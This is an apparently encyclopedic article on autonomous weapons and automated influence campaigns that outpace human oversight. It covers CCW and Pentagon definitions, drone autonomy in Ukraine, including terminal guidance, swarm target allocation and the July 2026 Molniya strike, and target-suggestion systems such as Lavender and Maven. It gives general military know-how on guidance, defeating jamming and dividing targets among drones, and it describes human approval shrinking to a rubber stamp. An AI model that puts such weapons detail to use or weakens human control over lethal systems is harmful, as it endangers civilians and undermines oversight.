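# Autonomous weapons and automated influence campaigns that act faster than human oversight

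## What are autonomous weapons and automated influence campaigns?

An autonomous weapon, once activated, identifies, selects and attacks targets without further action by a human operator. An influence campaign is a coordinated and usually covert effort to change what a public believes or does. It is automated when software writes the messages, runs the accounts and answers replies with little supervision. Navies have used simple autonomous weapons for decades, mostly to shoot down incoming missiles, and governments have run influence campaigns for much longer. Cheap drones, better sensors and AI models that can carry out long tasks have expanded what both can do. Both raise the worry that machines will act faster than the commanders, diplomats, courts, election officials and journalists whose job is to keep them in check.

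### Who picks the target

No treaty defines an autonomous weapon. The closest thing to agreed wording comes from the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 agreement that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, and its Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) has discussed the subject since 2017. The group's *Rolling text*, a draft dated 18 December 2025, covers any combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator stepping in to carry out those tasks. Identifying means recognising an object as, say, a radar or a tank, selecting means choosing that particular object as the target, and engaging means using force against it.

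The draft adds that a system still counts if a person sets the parameters of the target beforehand. For example, people may decide before launch that the weapon should look for radars, or for armoured vehicles inside a certain area during a certain hour. The machine then chooses which object fitting that description to hit. Setting parameters is a kind of control, but somebody always does it, so excluding weapons on that basis would leave the category empty.

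International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, divides this duty into four tasks: gathering information, assessing its reliability, classifying the target in law, and confirming that the object about to be struck is the one that was classified. A person who picks a target in advance can finish all four before launch, but a person who launches a weapon to search for its own targets cannot. They can know that rocket launchers are lawful targets without knowing whether an object that fits that description on a sensor is a rocket launcher or, in Sari's example, an ice-cream van.

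The International Committee of the Red Cross holds that when an autonomous weapon is activated, people must satisfy themselves that every strike it might make will be lawful, because nobody may delegate a legal judgement to a machine. Sari disagrees, arguing that at activation there is nothing yet to classify. On this reasoning, the Red Cross position, taken strictly, would make every autonomous weapon unlawful, which the Red Cross itself does not conclude.

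The expert group adopted a final version of its text on 4 September 2026. According to Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, it now covers weapons "capable of" doing these things "in a way that results in loss of life". That evening the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, put on record how delegations should read it. In the United Nations' automatic transcript, the chair rejects any test based on what a system's designers meant it for: "What matters is what a system is capable of doing." The chair also explained that the characterisation covers a weapon that an officer sends into an area to attack whatever tanks it finds there, but not one sent against a column of tanks the officer has already spotted, because in that case the officer has determined the targets.

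The United States uses a similar definition, which predates the CCW text. A Department of Defense directive, last revised in January 2023, covers any weapon that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Sari (2026) notes in a working paper that the directive defines an operator as a person, so another machine's approval would not count as intervention. The American definition leaves out "identify" and is not limited to lethal systems. It also expressly includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override. The CCW draft of December 2025 does not mention these weapons expressly, but it seems to cover them too, because a supervisor who watches without stopping the weapon has not intervened. In practice the two definitions would classify most weapons the same way, but the directive binds the US military and triggers a senior review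 of new weapons, whereas the CCW text is not binding.

Definitions this broad include a lot of old technology. Lundgren and Wood count missile interceptors, missiles that home in on radar signals, and even landmines. They also object to the "capable of" test, since an interceptor built only to destroy rockets can kill people when debris falls on a town. Narrower definitions cause worse problems. In 2017 the British defence ministry reserved the term "autonomous" for systems that understand "higher-level intent and direction", and could then state that it had no fully autonomous weapons and no plans to develop any. Other scholars require that the machine be able to change its own internal states. Lundgren and Wood answer that a weapon that rewrote its own rules in the field could never pass the legal tests for a new weapon, so this definition would make every autonomous weapon illegal by definition.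 The broad definition is more useful here, as long as readers don't take "autonomous" to mean "new", "intelligent" or "illegal".

### How much a person does

Military writers usually sort weapons by the part that a person plays once the weapon is running.

Under human approval, often called "in the loop", a person must authorise each attack. With a remotely piloted drone such as the American MQ-9 Reaper, a crew at a ground station watches the video, chooses the target and releases the missile. The drone may fly itself for hours, but that does not make it an autonomous weapon. Terminal guidance does not make a weapon autonomous either. This software steers a drone or missile through the last part of its flight after someone has chosen the target, so a small attack drone can hit a tank even if jamming cuts the radio link in the final seconds.

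Under human supervision, or "on the loop" control, the machine attacks unless a person stops it in time. In automatic mode, the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun on US Navy ships, detects fast objects heading towards the ship, uses their speed and course to classify them, and fires at those it classifies as threats. A sailor can stop it from firing at a friendly aircraft, but has only seconds to recognise the mistake.

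When humans are "out of the loop", they have no role after launch and cannot stop the attack. The standard example is the Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, which is a flying bomb that circles while it looks for a target. The Lieber Institute article describes the sequence. A crew launches the Harpy towards an area without knowing where any target is. The weapon scans for radar emissions, compares each signal with a stored library of enemy air-defence radars, and dives on a match. If the radar switches off, the Harpy breaks off the attack. People compiled the library and decided how close a match has to be, and the weapon finds the individual radar.

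There is no sharp line between human supervision and no human role. *Warfare* (2026), a reference entry on military AI, classifies the Phalanx as out of the loop because a human's ability to monitor and react "pales in comparison to the machine". The entry treats the difference as one of degree. That seems right, so knowing that a weapon has a stop button is of little use until we know how many seconds a person has to press it. Drone swarms, which share information and divide tasks among themselves, make the line even harder to draw because one person may be approving or supervising dozens of aircraft at once.

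Software that recognises targets automatically predates modern AI. It dates from the 1970s, according to the World Economic Forum's *Autonomous weapons are already here* (2017), and most of the deployed weapons that could find and attack targets alone in 2017 were defensive. Their recognition software got rapidly worse in bad weather and cluttered surroundings, where a soldier in a village is much harder to recognise than a missile over open sea.

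### Software that advises and software that acts

A decision-support system proposes targets or courses of action to people who make the formal decision. It may search drone video, phone records and satellite images and produce a ranked list of buildings to bomb. Because a person makes the choice, the system is not an autonomous weapon under either definition. But automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking, can reduce the person's approval to a formality.

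An AI agent is an AI model that plans and carries out many steps with tools. While a chatbot answers a question, an agent can search the web, write a program, run it, read the error message and try again, for hours if needed. An agent can probe a computer network for weaknesses if it has hacking tools, or run an influence campaign if it has a few hundred social media accounts. An AI persona swarm is a large set of fake online identities, each with its own name, history and writing style, that AI agents run and coordinate.

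Lundgren and Wood note that such a chatbot would fit the usual definition of an autonomous weapon almost word for word, since it selects targets (users) and engages them (with posts written for them). They offer this as proof that the definition is too loose, and few people would want one rule to govern both an armed drone and a fake account. The resemblance still matters because it shows what the physical and online cases have in common. Once a design works, another copy costs little to make. Each copy can react to what it meets, whether a jammed signal or a sceptical reply, without waiting for instructions. The number of copies no longer depends on how many trained people are available to run them.

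Autonomous weapons still differ greatly from online attacks. A weapon can kill within seconds of choosing a target, and nobody can undo that. After an online attack, a platform can delete a fake account, a newspaper can print a correction and a hospital can restore its files from a backup. But patients may have come to harm while the files were missing, and readers may go on believing what they read. Online personas are also cheaper to copy, because each one needs only a little computing time, while another drone needs a motor, a battery and an explosive charge.

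Autonomous weapons and influence campaigns also fall under different rules. International humanitarian law governs attacks in armed conflict, and most lawyers would apply it to a wartime cyber operation that caused physical destruction. Most influence campaigns take place in peacetime and injure nobody. Election law, criminal law and platforms' terms of service mainly govern these, along with a much-disputed international rule against coercive interference in another state's affairs. The American directive on autonomous weapons excludes cyber capabilities.

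### Three durations

People who say machines are "too fast" for humans often fail to distinguish three lengths of time: how long a weapon takes to arrive, how long a decision takes, and how long an institution takes to investigate, correct mistakes or make rules.

The curve of the Earth hides a low-flying missile from a ship's radar until it is close. A radar 20 metres above the water can detect a missile flying at 5 metres from a distance of roughly 4.12 × (√20 + √5), or 28 kilometres. At 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, the missile reaches the ship in about 90 seconds. At two and a half times the speed of sound, it takes about half a minute. An intercontinental ballistic missile takes about 30 minutes to reach its target. An online message arrives almost at once, though it may take days to gain an audience.

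How long a decision takes depends on the people and procedures involved. In July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The US Navy's investigation found that the captain had less than four minutes between first hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire. A few minutes is a reasonable estimate for an urgent decision in which someone has to gather reports, weigh them and give an order. Planned air strikes commonly take days to prepare.

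Institutions take months or years to respond. The Navy published its findings on the airliner within seven weeks, but the United States and Iran did not settle the resulting case until 1996. In October 2019, the US Senate's intelligence committee released its volume on Russia's social media campaign around the 2016 election. Making rules takes even longer. States began discussing autonomous weapons at the CCW in 2014. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* transcript, in den Bosch says the formal meetings of the last three years totaled 30 days. Le Poidevin reported for Reuters that the ambassador warned in March 2026 that states would be "overtaken by technological developments" if they waited. The review conference that November ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty, which JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous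 weapons* (2026) attributes to American and Russian opposition.

A person can't approve each shot when a threat arrives before they can decide. Navies accepted automatic fire from the Phalanx for this reason, long before AI entered the discussion. Even then, a person decides when to switch on the automatic mode, and has time to do so. The Harpy can circle for hours, which leaves ample time for a human decision, but no person has a view of the target and a link to the weapon. Its autonomy is a design choice, and a different design could let a person make the decision. The slowness of institutions would remain a problem even if a person approved every shot.

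### "Hyperwar" and the "battlefield singularity"

Today's worry about speed comes partly from the idea of "hyperwar", which John Allen, a retired US Marine Corps general, and Amir Husain, the founder of an AI company, described in the US Naval Institute's magazine *Proceedings* in 2017. They started from the OODA loop, a military model in which a fighter observes, orients, decides and acts, and whoever completes the cycle faster gains the advantage. They described hyperwar as conflict in which human decisions have almost disappeared from that loop. People set broad aims, and machines make the thousands of choices that follow, nearly instantly and in many places at once.

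Later that year the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published *Battlefield Singularity* by Elsa Kania, an analyst of the Chinese military. Kania found that Chinese military writers expected a similar change. One, at the army's command college, foresaw a battlefield "singularity", when combat moves too fast for the human brain and commanders have to hand much of the decision-making to machines.

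Both ideas were forecasts of a kind of war that no one had fought. Both rest on the assumption that decision time will be the bottleneck in most kinds of fighting, as it already is in missile defence. In both, rivals are caught in a trap where each side removes people from its decision-making for fear that the other will do so first. This could easily lead to "flash war", rapid escalation caused by automated systems reacting to each other before people can intervene.

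## How much do weapons now do without an operator?

The war in Ukraine is the best test so far of those forecasts. At the end of 2026, a person still picks the target in almost every drone attack there that reporters or investigators have described in detail. Software often flies the drone for the last kilometre or two, and on some models it also navigates and flags possible targets. Weapons that choose their own targets exist in small numbers. Russia and Ukraine both tested them in 2026, and Ukrainian investigators blame one, a Russian Molniya drone, for the deaths of three civilians in July.

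Most published figures come from drone manufacturers or a government at war, which both have reasons to exaggerate. The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) is a better guide to the period before 2026, as its reporter spent 18 months visiting factories, test ranges and front-line units. By late 2025, drones with some autonomous functions flew every day along the whole front, but drones under full human control were far more common and caused most of the wounds.

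### From launch to impact

An attack by a strike drone runs through navigation, detection, classification, tracking, terminal guidance and detonation.

On a short flight, the pilot of a first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small quadcopter, navigates by video through goggles. Drones that fly hundreds of kilometres used to rely on GPS, which Russia has jammed over the front and its own western territory. The same New York Times article describes a replacement from the American company Vermeer. Its software triangulates the drone's position by comparing the view from several cameras with a stored three-dimensional map. The module neither sends nor receives a signal, so it can't be jammed.

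Detection means finding a part of the picture that may be a target, and classification means labelling it. One neural network usually does both. Engineers train it on labelled video, and it then gives each object a score for every category in its training data, such as 0.85 for "truck". The engineers choose the score at which the software reports a target. With a lower threshold, it misses fewer trucks but labels more tractors as trucks. On the Bumblebee, a quadcopter from one of former Google chief Eric Schmidt's ventures, the software draws green squares around soldiers, vehicles and bunkers, often before the pilot has noticed them. The pilot then decides whether to attack.

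Tracking software can follow an object from frame to frame without having to identify it. NORDA Dynamics, a Ukrainian company, sells a module called Underdog that fits on other firms' drones. The pilot places a cursor over an object on the screen and approves a "pixel lock", and the software then tracks it. During a test flight, the drone's camera swung past the van where the pilot was sitting, and the screen briefly offered a lock on the van.

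Terminal guidance turns the tracked position into steering commands. The classic method, borrowed from guided missiles, relies on the fact that two moving objects will collide if the bearing between them stays constant while the distance shrinks. The software measures how fast the bearing to the target is changing and turns the drone in the same direction at a multiple of that rate, typically three to five times, until the bearing holds steady. Early Underdog modules could steer the drone for the last 400 metres of a flight, and by summer 2025 the modules could do so for the last 2,000. At 110 kilometres per hour, roughly the top speed of such a quadcopter, 400 metres takes 13 seconds and 2,000 metres takes more than a minute. In the test, the pilot took back control just before impact and spared the car. If jamming has cut the link, nobody can call off the attack, even if a bus pulls up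 beside the target.

Detonation is the simplest step. On most small attack drones a fuse sets off the charge on impact.

| Step | Ordinary FPV drone | FPV drone with terminal guidance | Molniya drone of July 2026, by Ukrainian accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | Pilot | Pilot | Software, on a programmed course |
| Detection and classification | Pilot | Pilot, sometimes with hints from software | Software |
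| Choice of target | Pilot | Pilot | Operator chooses the site, software chooses the object |
| Tracking and terminal guidance | Pilot | Software | Software |
| Detonation | Fuse | Fuse | Fuse |

### Jamming, pilots and cable

A jammer floods the radio frequencies that carry the pilot's commands and the drone's video. Both armies put jammers around command bunkers, artillery and expensive vehicles. Jamming works best near the target, where the drone is closest to the jammer and furthest from its pilot, so the link tends to fail when the pilot needs it most. Ukrainian developers responded by turning to machine vision, according to the Institute for the Study of War (2025), an American research group. Russia began using machine vision on the Lancet, a loitering munition, in the second half of 2023.

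In 2025 a Ukrainian team tried to hit a Russian drone crew in a warehouse at Borysivka, a village on the border. Jammers stopped two ordinary quadcopters. On the third attempt, the pilot and a navigator checked the building against a map, and the pilot flipped a switch that handed control to the software on a Bumblebee drone. The drone lost its radio link on the way down but still hit the building. The team needed the software because the link failed, not because the pilot had too little time to fly the last stretch.

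Fibre-optic cable also protects a drone from jamming, and it leaves the pilot in charge. The drone unreels a thin glass fibre behind it that carries commands and video, so there is no radio link to jam. The pilot has a clear picture until impact and can turn the drone away at the last moment. Russia was the first to use these drones at scale, according to The Strategist. The spool adds weight and limits range, and the fibre can snag or break, but where cable works, jamming is not a reason to let software control the final approach.

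Cable doesn't ease the shortage of pilots, because every drone still needs one. *Ukraine Drone Brief* (Kryzhanivska, 2026) reports that Ukraine set aside about 30 billion euros to buy 9 million drones in 2026. SkyFall, a Ukrainian manufacturer, can make 50,000 interceptor drones a month but finds it harder to train enough skilled pilots, according to *AI Is Making Ukraine Anti-Drone Systems Faster, More Accurate and Deadlier* (Varenikova, 2026). At the front, the flight from launch to final approach often takes more than 20 minutes, so a pilot flying one drone at a time can make at most three attacks an hour. When many Russian soldiers advance at once, some escape between flights.

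Jamming is therefore a reason to automate the end of the flight, while a shortage of pilots is a reason to automate everything else, including the launch, the search and eventually the choice of target.

### Hit rates and failures

The most quoted figures come from Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government now at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Bondar says autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that hit their target from 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent (Breaking Defense, 2025). An army would then need fewer than two drones for each hit, instead of five to ten. These round ranges look like estimates from people who use or build the drones. A fair trial would send the same pilots against the same targets with and without the software.

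Manufacturers and officials give similar or higher numbers. A sales pamphlet for the Bumblebee advertised a direct-hit rate above 70 per cent. Mykhailo Fedorov, who ran Ukraine's drone programmes before serving as defence minister for six months in 2026, put the rate for Merops, an interceptor from Schmidt's venture, as high as 95 per cent. But technicians at the front told The New York Times that AI-guided weapons tend to be brittle and less accurate than those under skilled human control. Both accounts can be true. The software may well be less accurate than a good pilot with a clear link, but it does better than one who has lost the video feed.

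How well these weapons work depends heavily on conditions. NORDA's test took place in daylight over open fields, with one slow car and no power lines or traffic. The Bumblebee had no night camera, and a Russian analyst who studied it found its weather protection inadequate. At Borysivka, the Bumblebee struck an outside wall, and nobody could tell whether it had hurt anyone inside.

Decoys can trick software into classifying them as weapons. The Russian and Ukrainian armies both set out wooden and inflatable guns, and Russia mixes cheap dummies with its Shaheds, the Iranian-designed flying bombs that it launches at Ukrainian cities. In a SkyFall demonstration that Varenikova describes, the target was a lightweight replica of a Shahed, and the software marked it with a green square, as the engineers intended. The software would presumably mark a convincing dummy in combat the same way.

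People are even harder to classify. Varenikova reports that telling friendly soldiers from enemy ones "remains a major challenge". The law also protects soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight, and from above they can look much like soldiers who are still fighting.

Links fail for reasons other than jamming. In November 2026, new speed restrictions on Starshield, SpaceX's satellite service for governments, disrupted Ukrainian crews hunting Shaheds. Three days later, every mission that used the service had failed, according to Kryzhanivska. Such failures give armies another reason to put the software on the drone itself.

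### Interceptors, ground robots and training data

Among systems in which a person still approves each attack, those for air defence are the most automated. SkyFall's P1-Sun Long is a small four-propeller rocket that rams Shahed drones. In a demonstration, a pilot guided it into the air, and the software spotted a decoy long before the pilot could have. The pilot flew closer until the shape was clear, ordered the software to follow it, and then let go of the controls. Once the interceptor was close enough, the pilot pressed a button to start the final attack.

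The software can detect a target at up to 800 metres, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine unveils long-range AI interceptor drone, NYT reports* (2026). An interceptor chasing a propeller-driven Shahed and gaining 30 metres per second on it would close that distance in 27 seconds, which is enough time for an operator to look and press a button. Russia now also launches jet-powered versions. If one flying at 500 kilometres per hour approached an interceptor flying head-on at 300, they would close the same distance in less than four seconds. Human approval at that stage would mean little, although a person could still authorise the attack earlier, from a radar track.

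These systems account for a small share of interceptions. SkyFall claimed dozens of AI-assisted hits between November 2025 and June 2026. By April 2026, P1-Sun interceptors of all types had shot down more than 3,000 Shaheds that year, according to an official quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian P1-Sun drones down 3,000-plus Shaheds in 2026* (2026).

Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* reports that Fedorov also announced that 95 per cent of an interceptor's attack on a Shahed over the Kharkiv region had been automated. The percentage is hard to interpret because the steps of an attack are not equally important. Varenikova explains that with this system, made by the start-up MaXon, an operator selects the target and authorises the attack before the software takes over. The remaining 5 per cent therefore includes all of the human approval. SkyFall is testing interceptors that would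 launch themselves when radar detects an attack, which would remove part of that approval.

Calling ground robots "unmanned" can be misleading, because a person may be steering them remotely. Ground robots completed more than 22,000 missions along the front in the first three months of 2026, according to The Decoder. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Robotic Army Is Growing Fast* reports that Ukraine's defence ministry later counted over 203,000 supply and evacuation missions for the year. Most of this work is hauling ammunition and fetching the wounded. In an assault near Lyptsi in December 2024, people steered every ground robot by remote control. Some armed vehicles now use AI to spot incoming FPV drones for their machine guns, a task where a second or two matters.

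Better recognition depends on examples, and few armies have as many as Ukraine's. SkyFall trained its interceptor on more than 10,000 videos of real interceptions. *Ukraine to Make Drone Videos Available for Training A.I. Models* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the defence ministry said it would open millions of drone videos and other battlefield data to Ukrainian and allied companies. Kramer writes in *Enter the killer robots* that the library holds more than 5 million annotated videos, including footage of how people run or hide as a drone closes in. Companies that use it must give Ukraine the models they train, and about 20 have shown interest.

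Fedorov's aides told Kramer that the work mostly involves recognising equipment, but SkyFall has been testing software that picks out people. At its forest range, employees walked around pretending to be Russians while a drone locked on to one of them and waited for the pilot's order. Opening the data will spread this ability to other armies, though a model trained on Ukrainian fields and Soviet-designed vehicles could make more mistakes in a city elsewhere.

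### How a swarm divides its targets

A true drone swarm would ease the pilot shortage most, but much of what Ukrainian companies call swarming falls short of that. With Pasika, a system from Sine Engineering, one pilot can manage dozens of drones while they take off, fly to an area and hover. Each drone finds its position by comparing when signals arrive from radio beacons at known places. In the training session that The New York Times attended, pilots then took over the drones and flew the attacks by hand.

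Software from another Ukrainian company, Swarmer, automates more of the attack. People set the target, and a typical group of three drones carries out the rest of the mission. One scouts, while the two bombers coordinate when to attack based on their distance from the target, remaining battery and munitions.

Dividing several targets among drones is a harder problem, but software can solve it. In an invented example, three drones approach a howitzer and a truck, which their commander valued at 10 and 4 before launch. Each drone has a 70 per cent chance of destroying whatever it attacks. The drones choose in turn, and each tells the others its choice. Each picks the target where it adds the most expected value, allowing for the chance that an earlier drone has destroyed it.

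| Drone | Expected gain from howitzer | Expected gain from truck | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 × 0.7 = 7.0 | 4 × 0.7 = 2.8 | Howitzer |
| Second | 10 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 2.1 | 4 × 0.7 = 2.8 | Truck |
| Third | 10 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 2.1 | 4 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.84 | Howitzer |

Together, the three drones would destroy an average of 11.9 points' worth of equipment. Without a link between them, each would make the same calculation as the first drone and attack the howitzer, and the expected total would be about 9.7. Jamming therefore makes a swarm less efficient even when every drone in it can fly and aim on its own. If the howitzer is a wooden decoy, the linked swarm wastes two of its three drones.

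The commander in this example never approves an attack on that howitzer, and controls the swarm only through the values and other parameters set before launch. A real swarm would also account for distance and fuel, and have to repeat the calculation whenever it lost a drone or found a new target.

### What changed in 2026

At the end of 2025, The New York Times reported that long-endurance weapons that could identify, rank and pursue several kinds of target without human action had "yet to appear". CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* similarly concluded that Ukrainian systems typically did not find, select and engage targets on their own.

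The Harpy has chosen its own targets since the 1990s, but it does not meet the newspaper's test because it hunts only radars. By late 2025 the Ukrainian company X-Drone had trained long-range drones to find and hit an oil tank without a pilot. In the UN expert group chair's interpretation, whether these drones are autonomous weapons depends on whether planners had already located the particular tank. In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence said that a Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets by itself.

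In June 2026 a Ukrainian drone manufacturer, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, told *New Scientist* that in a 2024 test, ten quadcopters flew to the front in a "Terminator mode" and attacked whatever they found, with no link to an operator. Tom's Hardware reports that piloted drones sent to look afterwards found "a couple of soldiers, one truck". If this is accurate, software selected and killed people two years before the public heard of it. But the account comes from one manufacturer, and Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) treats it as unconfirmed. Ukraine's own rules prohibit fully autonomous targeting at the final stage, according to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026). A weapon that attacks everything in an area also shows little ability to tell one kind of target from another.

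In July Fedorov, by then out of office, said that Ukraine had struck Russian-occupied Crimea using a drone that chooses targets without a radio connection. The drone was not yet in mass production, according to *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says* (Kramer, 2026).

The third case has the best evidence. On 6 July, Russian drones attacked a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. *NYT* (Meduza, 2026) reports that Ukrainian investigators told The New York Times the fatal drone flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. The drones carried cameras and Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers, but no antennas for contact with an operator. The minicomputers cost a few hundred dollars. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) notes that Nvidia does not sell them in Russia, but buyers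 can get them through resale markets. The computer in the drone that struck the city was unencrypted, so experts could read its terrain images and target-recognition code.

The investigators believe that an operator programmed each drone to fly to a site such as a petrol station, where the software searched for an object it had been trained to recognise, such as a propane tank. One drone crashed into a wall before reaching such an object, and its wreckage killed the three people, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026).

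The missing antennas show that nobody was steering at the end, but a drone flying to fixed coordinates would not need an antenna either. Only the recognition code suggests that software chose the target, and only Ukrainian officials are known to have examined it. Reporters photographed the minicomputers in two other drones, but the article did not show the wreckage of the fatal one. The evidence is good, though it comes from one side of a war, and it is more specific than anything published about earlier cases.

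Even if every detail is right, people chose the petrol station and the software chose only the tank. This could be called an elaborate form of terminal guidance if the station was the target, or an autonomous weapon if the target was the tank. "Autonomous weapon" seems the better description if the drone could have hit any of several objects, because the operator then did not know which one it would attack. Neither description makes the site a lawful target, and it was the operator who decided to attack it.

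Nothing published so far shows a drone that ranks different kinds of target over a long search, so the 2025 finding still holds as worded. That finding does not mean that people make every final choice. On 2 December 2026 Russia struck Kyiv with drones that use autonomous guidance, and some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator, according to Kryzhanivska. Analysts suspect Russia's recent daytime attacks are partly meant to train and calibrate such systems.

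### Libya and other conflicts

An earlier case drew more attention on much thinner evidence. In March 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that forces loyal to Libya's government had pursued retreating fighters in 2020 with drones and autonomous weapons, including the Kargu-2, a Turkish quadcopter that carries explosives. The panel wrote that operators had programmed the weapons to attack without a data link. Headlines announced the first killing by a robot, but the panel had not said that a Kargu-2 killed anyone, and it published no proof that one had selected a target. Wreckage can prove that a weapon was present without showing which mode it was in. The manufacturer said that an operator has to choose the target and order the strike.

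Israel has the longest record with weapons that need no approval for each attack. Besides the Harpy, it has Trophy, a radar-guided system mounted on tanks that automatically fires at incoming rockets. The Israeli army also used a drone swarm in Gaza in May 2021, though it is unclear from public accounts how much the drones operated without human control. The better-known software Israel used in the later Gaza war was for decision support.

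Despite its experience with the Phalanx, the United States has been slow to field cheap attack drones. Its Replicator programme began in 2023 with the aim of fielding thousands of autonomous systems within two years, but press reports indicate that it had delivered only hundreds by the deadline. The Pentagon now plans to establish an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027. War with Iran in 2026 added a financial argument for automation, because the United States, Israel and the Gulf states fired hundreds of costly missiles at cheap Shahed drones.

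China's army has not fought a major war since 1979, so the evidence about its weapons comes from exhibitions, exercises and export brochures. In 2019 the American defence secretary said Chinese companies were selling drones advertised as capable of full autonomy, including lethal strikes. Such advertisements are weak evidence of how well the drones perform against jamming and decoys, or of whether buyers would trust them to choose targets.

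In Sudan's civil war, the army and the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces both use imported drones. Remote pilots control some of them, and others fly to coordinates that people enter beforehand. No public investigation has shown any of these drones selecting its own target. In January 2025, a drone attack on the last working hospital in the besieged city of El Fasher killed about 70 people.

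## Does human approval mean much when software proposes the targets?

In Gaza and Iran, the Israeli and American armed forces used software to propose targets faster than their analysts could find them alone. Both say that human commanders decided on the strikes. The value of that approval depends on how long the reviewer has, and at least as much on whether the reviewer looks at anything besides what the software displays.

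### From sensor data to a target list

Before a decision-support system can rank targets, it has to match the images, phone records and analysts' reports that concern the same person or place. A phone number, a face and a street address may all belong to one man, or to two cousins who share a phone. A mistake in matching carries into the ranking and every later step.

The software then scores each person or building by how closely they resemble examples the army has already identified, such as known militants. Officers set a threshold, and any person or building that scores above it becomes a suggested target. IEMed (2025), a research institute in Barcelona, points out that this threshold affects how selective a bombing campaign can be. Suppose 200 buildings score above 90 and 2,000 score above 60. Lowering the threshold from 90 to 60 gives the army ten times as many targets without any new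 information, and the added targets are the most doubtful.

Some systems also plan the attack. The American Maven Smart System matches units to targets and proposes courses of action, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). According to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), it can also work out the fuel and munitions for a strike, and it cuts planning from hours or days to minutes.

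People can check a proposed target at several points. The IDF (2024), Israel's armed forces, describes a procedure in which an analyst examines the sources behind a suggestion and an intelligence officer approves the target. An operational commander then decides whether to strike, after a separate estimate of the harm to civilians. In the United States, Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, maintains a list of fixed targets for years, and military lawyers scrutinise it. Other reviewers look again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, according to Albergotti. All these checks can fail together if everyone relies on the same database entry.

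### Lavender and Gospel in Gaza

Israel's Gospel system (Habsora in Hebrew) suggests buildings and other objects as targets, while its Lavender system suggests people. Gospel generated up to 100 targets a day, according to GRIP (2025), a Belgian peace research group, whereas human analysts used to find about 50 a year. By mid-December 2023, Israeli forces had struck more than 22,000 targets in Gaza. The military said it was using AI to select many of them, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023).

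The main account of Lavender comes from the journalist Yuval Abraham, who interviewed six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers for *+972 Magazine* in 2024. As Fortune (2024) summarises it, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, and its list of potential targets held as many as 37,000 people at one point. The officers said Lavender identified militants correctly about 90 per cent of the time and that they spent only seconds on each name, mostly confirming that the target was a man. One officer said this normally took "20 seconds" and described the staff as a "rubber stamp" (reprinted in Longreads, 2024).

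If 10 per cent of the names were wrong, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were not militants. Checking that the target was a man would catch the mistake if a phone had passed to a woman, but not if the software had flagged a male civil defence worker because his movements resembled a fighter's. The data used to train Lavender reportedly included some civil defence workers.

Checking 37,000 people for 20 seconds each takes 206 hours, or about five weeks' work for one officer. Giving each person an hour would have taken 100 analysts 46 eight-hour days. A large army could have found that much skilled labour, so if the officers' account is right, the short checks were a choice about staff and priorities.

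The IDF rejects this account. It calls Lavender a database that cross-references existing intelligence, and says an entry in it can never be the sole basis for attacking someone. In another statement, reproduced by the AI Incident Database, it denied using any AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". That is hard to reconcile with what three people familiar with the systems told The Washington Post, as reported by The Jerusalem Post. They said Lavender estimated how likely each person was to belong to Hamas or Islamic Jihad. Being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant or frequently changing address or phone number could raise a person's score. The war drove most of Gaza's population from their homes, so many civilians changed address too.

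There is good evidence that Israel used these tools widely. A researcher writing in the London Review of Books confirmed this with separate sources. The researcher also confirmed the use of a third tool, Where's Daddy, which alerts the air force when a target enters the family home. Evidence about error rates and checking is weaker, because it comes from unnamed officers and the army has not let outsiders examine the systems. The army's written rules require an independent check, but we can't tell from them how long officers spent on one.

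Lavender could have led to many civilian deaths even if it had identified every fighter correctly, because a bomb dropped on a fighter at home may also kill the fighter's children. David Omand, a former head of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, argued in The National (2024) that any fault lay in rules of engagement written by people. The New York Times later found that an Israeli order of 7 October 2023 let officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a single strike. Nobody outside the Israeli army has the data to tell how many civilians died in strikes on correctly identified fighters and how many died because of misidentification.

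### Maven in the war with Iran

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to label objects in drone video. The system that grew out of it, built by the software company Palantir, now combines many kinds of intelligence. It also uses Claude, an AI model from Anthropic, a company then in dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. The Decoder reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war, but The New York Times reported in March that it "does not directly create targets" and helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers.

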